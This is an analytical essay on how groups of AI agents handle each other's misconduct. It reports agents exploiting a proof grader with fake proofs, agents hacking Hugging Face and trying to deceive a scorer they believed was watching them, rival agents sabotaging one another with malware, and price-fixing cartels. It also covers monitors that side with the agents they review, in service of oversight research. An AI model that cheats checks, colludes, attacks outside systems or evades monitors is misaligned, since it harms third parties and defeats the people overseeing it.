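The blackjack scores show the method at its best, because they come from the strongest of several methods for each family and the probes were less reliable in other scenarios, including committee votes and sabotaged code reviews. When collusion is rare, even a probe that scores 0.99 can raise many false alarms. The researchers also trained the probes on collusion they had staged, and unprompted collusion may look different inside a model.

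Using a probe also requires access to the model's activations. Developers have this access for their own models, and anyone can get it for a model whose weights are public. An outside auditor who can only send questions to a company's model and read the answers cannot use a probe unless the company cooperates.

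## What groups of AI agents did about each other's misconduct

Researchers had assigned the monitors in those experiments only to monitor. Most agents that work in groups have other tasks and come across another agent's misconduct, if at all, while doing them. Several cases from 2026 show how agents behaved when nobody had assigned them to monitor the others.

### Fake proofs at Google DeepMind

Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to see how a large group of agents would collaborate on mathematics, and published the result in September 2026 as *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers gave 100 agents 71 statements to prove in Lean, a language in which software can check a proof. The agents could post on a public board,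 message one another privately, and read a library of every proof the grader had accepted. Each statement belonged permanently to the first agent whose proof of it was accepted.

All the agents were copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, though tbreak reports that each had a randomly chosen mathematical persona. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that any attempt would fail and earn no credit. Only the grader enforced this, and it had a flaw.

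The agents solved 37 problems honestly in the first hour. Then one of them found that it could redefine the symbols in a problem to make a hard conjecture trivially true without changing the wording that the grader compared. Its fake proofs passed and went into the library, where agents looking for good techniques worked out the trick and copied it. About 27 minutes later, the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

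Paglieri and colleagues found that 9% of the agents used the exploit and ignored the rules, and 5% held back at first but then used it. Another 24% refused and raised the alarm. The remaining 62% kept working on real proofs and never noticed the cheating. So 24 of the 38 agents that knew about the cheating objected to it, though nobody had asked them to enforce anything.

One objector told three peers that "we have been swindled", filed formal complaints, and stopped work until the organisers put things right. Another privately confirmed that the flaw could be exploited, declined to use it, posted a public warning and quit. Others asked the organisers to take credit away from the agents that cheated and reopen the problems, or suggested repairs to the grader. Some of the agents that cheated also reported the flaw.

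None of this stopped the cheating. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes the paper's explanation that agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise its submitter. The organisers had set up an address for complaints but didn't check it until the run was over. The objectors had the motive that Madison asked for but almost none of the means. Paglieri and colleagues call this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity" (quoted in tbreak).

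Only one agent could claim each problem, so a fake proof took that chance away from the agents working on the problem honestly. This gave them a selfish reason to expose the fraud, besides any objection to cheating itself. It also gave them just as good a reason to join in. One agent that changed sides had watched fake proofs pass and decided that the threat of zero credit "now appears to be a bluff". Another wrote that it had to cheat faster as the problems ran out. It is perhaps surprising that only five agents changed sides, since cheating brought credit at once while complaining brought nothing.

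Anyone reading the complaints would have had less than half an hour to act on them. An automatic rule could be quicker. If any agent could have frozen a disputed problem until a person had looked at it, the first few objections might have stopped the sweep. But a dishonest agent could then freeze a rival's genuine proof, so the organisers would also need a penalty for baseless disputes. Paglieri and colleagues look for such rules in the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. They recommend harsher sanctions for more serious offences, a procedure for settling conflicts, and a say for the agents in making the rules.

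The library and the message board spread the exploit, but they also let honest agents see the fake proofs and warn others. This is a reason not to cut the agents off from each other as a precaution.

The same split between cheats, converts and objectors reappeared in independent runs. However, at least one objector guessed that the organisers had planted the unsolved problems to see whether agents would cheat. An agent that suspects it is being tested may protest more than it otherwise would.

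### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a much larger group of agents did nearly the opposite. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

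The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of them and meant to keep them isolated. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, which they did not intend. Agents stuck with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave each other messages.

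Roughly 1,200 agents joined the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

They did all this to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could get a pass on tasks they couldn't do. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified flaw. Believing they were monitored did not stop them from cheating. Much of the group's work went into deceiving the monitor, although OpenAI had set up no such check.

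METR had AI agents classify the reasons that appeared in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the results closely.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
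| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the practice program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The wish to help peers was probably more important than its place in the table suggests, because it also kept the group working before the attack. Agents posted discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and METR did not notice any that tried to benefit from others' work without contributing. Some even ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressured those that hesitated. One agent that had second thoughts had earlier written, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." These agents usually helped one another without getting anything in return, like the monitor in the bribery example that shares the agent's goal.

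Many of the agents recognised that they were doing something they shouldn't. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did, but there were exceptions. One agent concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third wanted to email the owner of a dataset to ask for access, and asked its peers on the message board to consent or veto. One vetoed it as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the agent dropped the idea.

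That veto was one of several conventions the agents had developed. An agent could own a piece of shared work, put a hold on it, or block a step that another proposed. The agents often respected these conventions, though one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky step and went ahead when nobody replied. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. So the agents were able to check one another and were in the habit of doing it, but they did it mostly to protect the group's project from its own members' mistakes, and very seldom to protect anybody outside the group.

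A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a person, and none of them tried. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no obvious way to report and did not look for one. Some took their concerns to the message board, as if it were the proper authority. DeepMind's agents, by contrast, had an address for complaints, though nobody was reading it.

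### How far to generalise from the attack

The 90% figure does not describe OpenAI's agents in general. The 1,200 on the board were a small fraction of those that OpenAI launched, and most of these agents found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, suggests in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that this may have made them easier to influence, because the group gave them a justification for what they were already doing.

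About 95% of the participants ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests and had used models that were less likely than usual to refuse hacking tasks. The incident therefore shows what agents did without monitors, but it provides very little evidence about how well a monitor would have worked.

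Training may explain much of the obedience. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that an important cause was subagent training, in which a model learns to take assignments from a coordinating agent. METR's remit did not include finding out how the behaviour arose. If OpenAI is right, the agents carried a useful habit into a setting where it did harm, which would be less worrying than if they had worked out for themselves that they should band together. It would still be hard to fix, because developers want agents that readily accept assignments.

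Clark describes a similar case, in which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki in June. The agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it, and they used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories. So at least two developers' models have done this, although Anderson thinks the Anthropic case is less serious and suspects that Anthropic also trains subagents.

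Anderson argues that groups like these will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents do. An agent with a large goal is more likely to get stuck alone and recruit others, and persistent groups are more likely to survive attempts to shut them down. He admits the July incident is mixed evidence for this. The agents sought each other out when they were stuck, but the group never pursued much more than a passing score, even as its power grew over several days.

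### Asking a participant to investigate

The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of words long or nearly so. They could not read them all, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. They had agents manage trees of other agents, and used around $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free.

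Some of its failures were ordinary. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice errors like these, because the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and the underlying messages were hard to understand out of context.

GPT-5.6 Sol also often took on the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, a failure that bears more directly on whether models can police each other. In one case, an attacker proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described it as harmless. The analysis agent that wrote this up failed to make clear that the behaviour was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it said the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying,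 because other attackers had approved it on the message board.

METR saw no sign that either analysis agent had deliberately played down the deception, and it did not catch any analysis agent lying. But it could not rule out a lie. The model had already cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and reading hundreds of accounts of agents colluding might have made it more inclined to collude. A subtle omission would also have been very hard to spot.

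This uncertainty affects some findings more than others. The claims that agents hardly ever considered alerting a human and that they seldom tried to hide from humans, as opposed to automatic checks, both come from GPT-5.6 Sol's searches. People could reject bad examples the model found, but they had no practical way to discover good ones it left out. The claim about hiding deserves more suspicion, because a model protecting its peers would have had a strong reason to conceal their attempts to hide from humans but no obvious reason to conceal their attempts to alert one.

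Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the ones it watches, which he says is already usual, and ideally come from a different model family, which is not usual. He worries more about sudden changes than about shared ignorance. If something in a message or a shared codebase turns one agent towards misconduct, it may do the same to every copy that reads it, including a copy assigned to report misconduct. A model from another developer would at least have taken no part in the July attack, but it might still have shared many of GPT-5.6 Sol's blind spots. OpenAI might also have refused to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor, though it could have run a model with public weights on its own machines.

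The human investigators were not entirely independent either. METR accepted no payment, but OpenAI invited it, defined the period it examined, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders again influenced some judgement calls in drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. An auditor that needs the company's goodwill to be invited back has a milder form of the problem that Gujarat's pollution auditors had, even if it is unpaid.

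### Agents with conflicting instructions

If agents that share an aim protect each other, a developer might try giving them opposed aims. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that shows the harm this can do. Three copies of one Claude model had instructions to translate the same program, each into a different programming language. At the start, none had any indication that the others existed. They had four hours, and Anthropic repeated the exercise 120 times for each model it tested.

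Every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the shared machine and released increasingly aggressive malware. Some tried to pass their work off as another agent's. The agents counteracted each other's ambitions, but this didn't help the people who wanted the program translated.

Models differed greatly in how the fight ended. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent forced the others out or the fight never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had won by force and then given back what it took. In many truces, the agents apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to step in. Anthropic warns that greater ability alone does not explain the truces, because its most capable models were also quick to lock other agents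 out.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled their conflict by agreeing to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the program performed best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour it, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their own instructions. The settlement was possibly sensible, but the agents had decided whose instructions to follow without involving the developer.

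The Constitution's branches also have conflicting aims, but a president's veto stops a bill without shutting down Congress. Each of these agents could disable the others completely, and they had no neutral party to settle their disputes. A developer who wants rivalry without sabotage would have to let agents block a particular change but not remove whoever proposed it.

### Rivals that fixed prices

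Rivals can also find that they gain more by cooperating. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a game in which each sold the same product, bought it at the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. Competition in such a game should push prices down towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Following Drexler's advice to control all private communication would not have prevented that.

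AI models have also fixed prices several times in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which they run competing vending machines. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price-fixing in the Arena, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

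These cartels were not always stable. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulated year in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed. Its self-interest would have benefited customers, but it did not report the agreement, so anyone relying on a cartel member to expose the cartel would not have found out about it.

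Debate avoids part of this problem because debaters, unlike sellers, have no profit from customers to share. A developer who plans to make agents compete therefore needs to ask whether the agents could all do better at someone else's expense. For instance, an agent that reviews another's work for a share of the same project's bonus is closer to a seller than to a debater.

Training seems to affect how readily Claude models collude. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed the lying and the cartels in the Arena to training on business tasks and training meant to make Claude resist hostile agents. Anthropic left out both for Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared. Andon Labs saw deceptive negotiation return with Fable 5. Leaving out training to prevent collusion can therefore conflict with a developer's other goals, since teaching an agent to resist exploitation may also make it more likely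 to exploit others.

Anderson doubts that developers can solve this by adding another model during training to penalise bad behaviour. As long as collusion earns a high reward, training will favour agents that collude in ways the added model misses, or that get it to collude with them.

### Why the groups behaved so differently

The DeepMind run shows that agents will sometimes object to cheating without being told to. If the searches of the transcripts were accurate, the July attack shows that hundreds of agents can join in serious misconduct without any of them alerting a human. Each is a single case, so neither establishes how often agents would do the same elsewhere. Anthropic's experiments come closer, because Anthropic repeated them many times and could compare models, but each experiment used only one kind of scenario.

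The table compares the cases by how one agent's misconduct affected the others. The comparison is an interpretation that none of the sources makes.

| Case | Effect of misconduct on the other agents | What agents that knew of it mostly did |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's proofs | It took problems they might have solved | Objected |
| Hugging Face | It might help them all to pass | Joined in |
| Conflicting instructions | It destroyed their work | Retaliated, or made a truce |
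| Price-fixing | It raised every seller's profits | Joined, though one cheated on the deal |

Agents resisted misconduct that hurt them and went along with misconduct that helped them, roughly as Madison would have predicted. This suggests that the good behaviour at DeepMind was partly due to a scoring rule that let only one agent claim each problem.

But the cases differ in too many other ways for the pattern to be conclusive. DeepMind's agents and OpenAI's ran on different companies' models, which were trained differently. DeepMind's agents were instructed to act as scholars at a conference, where outrage at fraud is in character, and they had a place to complain. They also worked in the open, which Paglieri and colleagues consider important, contrasting their case with others in which agents coordinated through hidden channels and few dissented. OpenAI's agents reached their message board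 mostly because they were already willing to cheat, while DeepMind's had access to theirs from the start.

DeepMind's hundred agents split into camps even though they were copies of one model. Yet Anthropic found that copies in the same situation often made the same choice, even when they had countless options. In one run, 18 of 30 agents gave a code branch the same name. The most likely explanation for the difference is that DeepMind's agents had seen different things. Some found the exploit in a surprising proof in the library, some heard about it in a warning from a peer, and most never came across it.

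An agent that notices misconduct also has to convince the others. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and facts that only one of them knew favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17 to 36%. In most of these groups, a lone objector would probably have lost the vote.

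Sometimes agents can't see any misconduct in their peers' work. In 2025 a hacking group used Claude for an espionage campaign by having it split the work into harmless-looking pieces and give them to separate Claude subagents. None of the subagents could see a crime, even if they would have been willing to report one. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors also fail against this tactic when they read one agent's record at a time, so somebody has to look at the group's work as a whole.

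To find out how much of the resistance at DeepMind came from rivalry, a developer could rerun the same hundred agents and let any number of them claim credit for the same problem, so that honest agents would lose nothing when others cheated. If about as many agents still objected, they would have been defending the rule rather than their scores, and the reverse would be true if most stopped objecting. Another run, in which a person or program responded to the complaints, would show whether objectors who can get results also persuade wavering agents.
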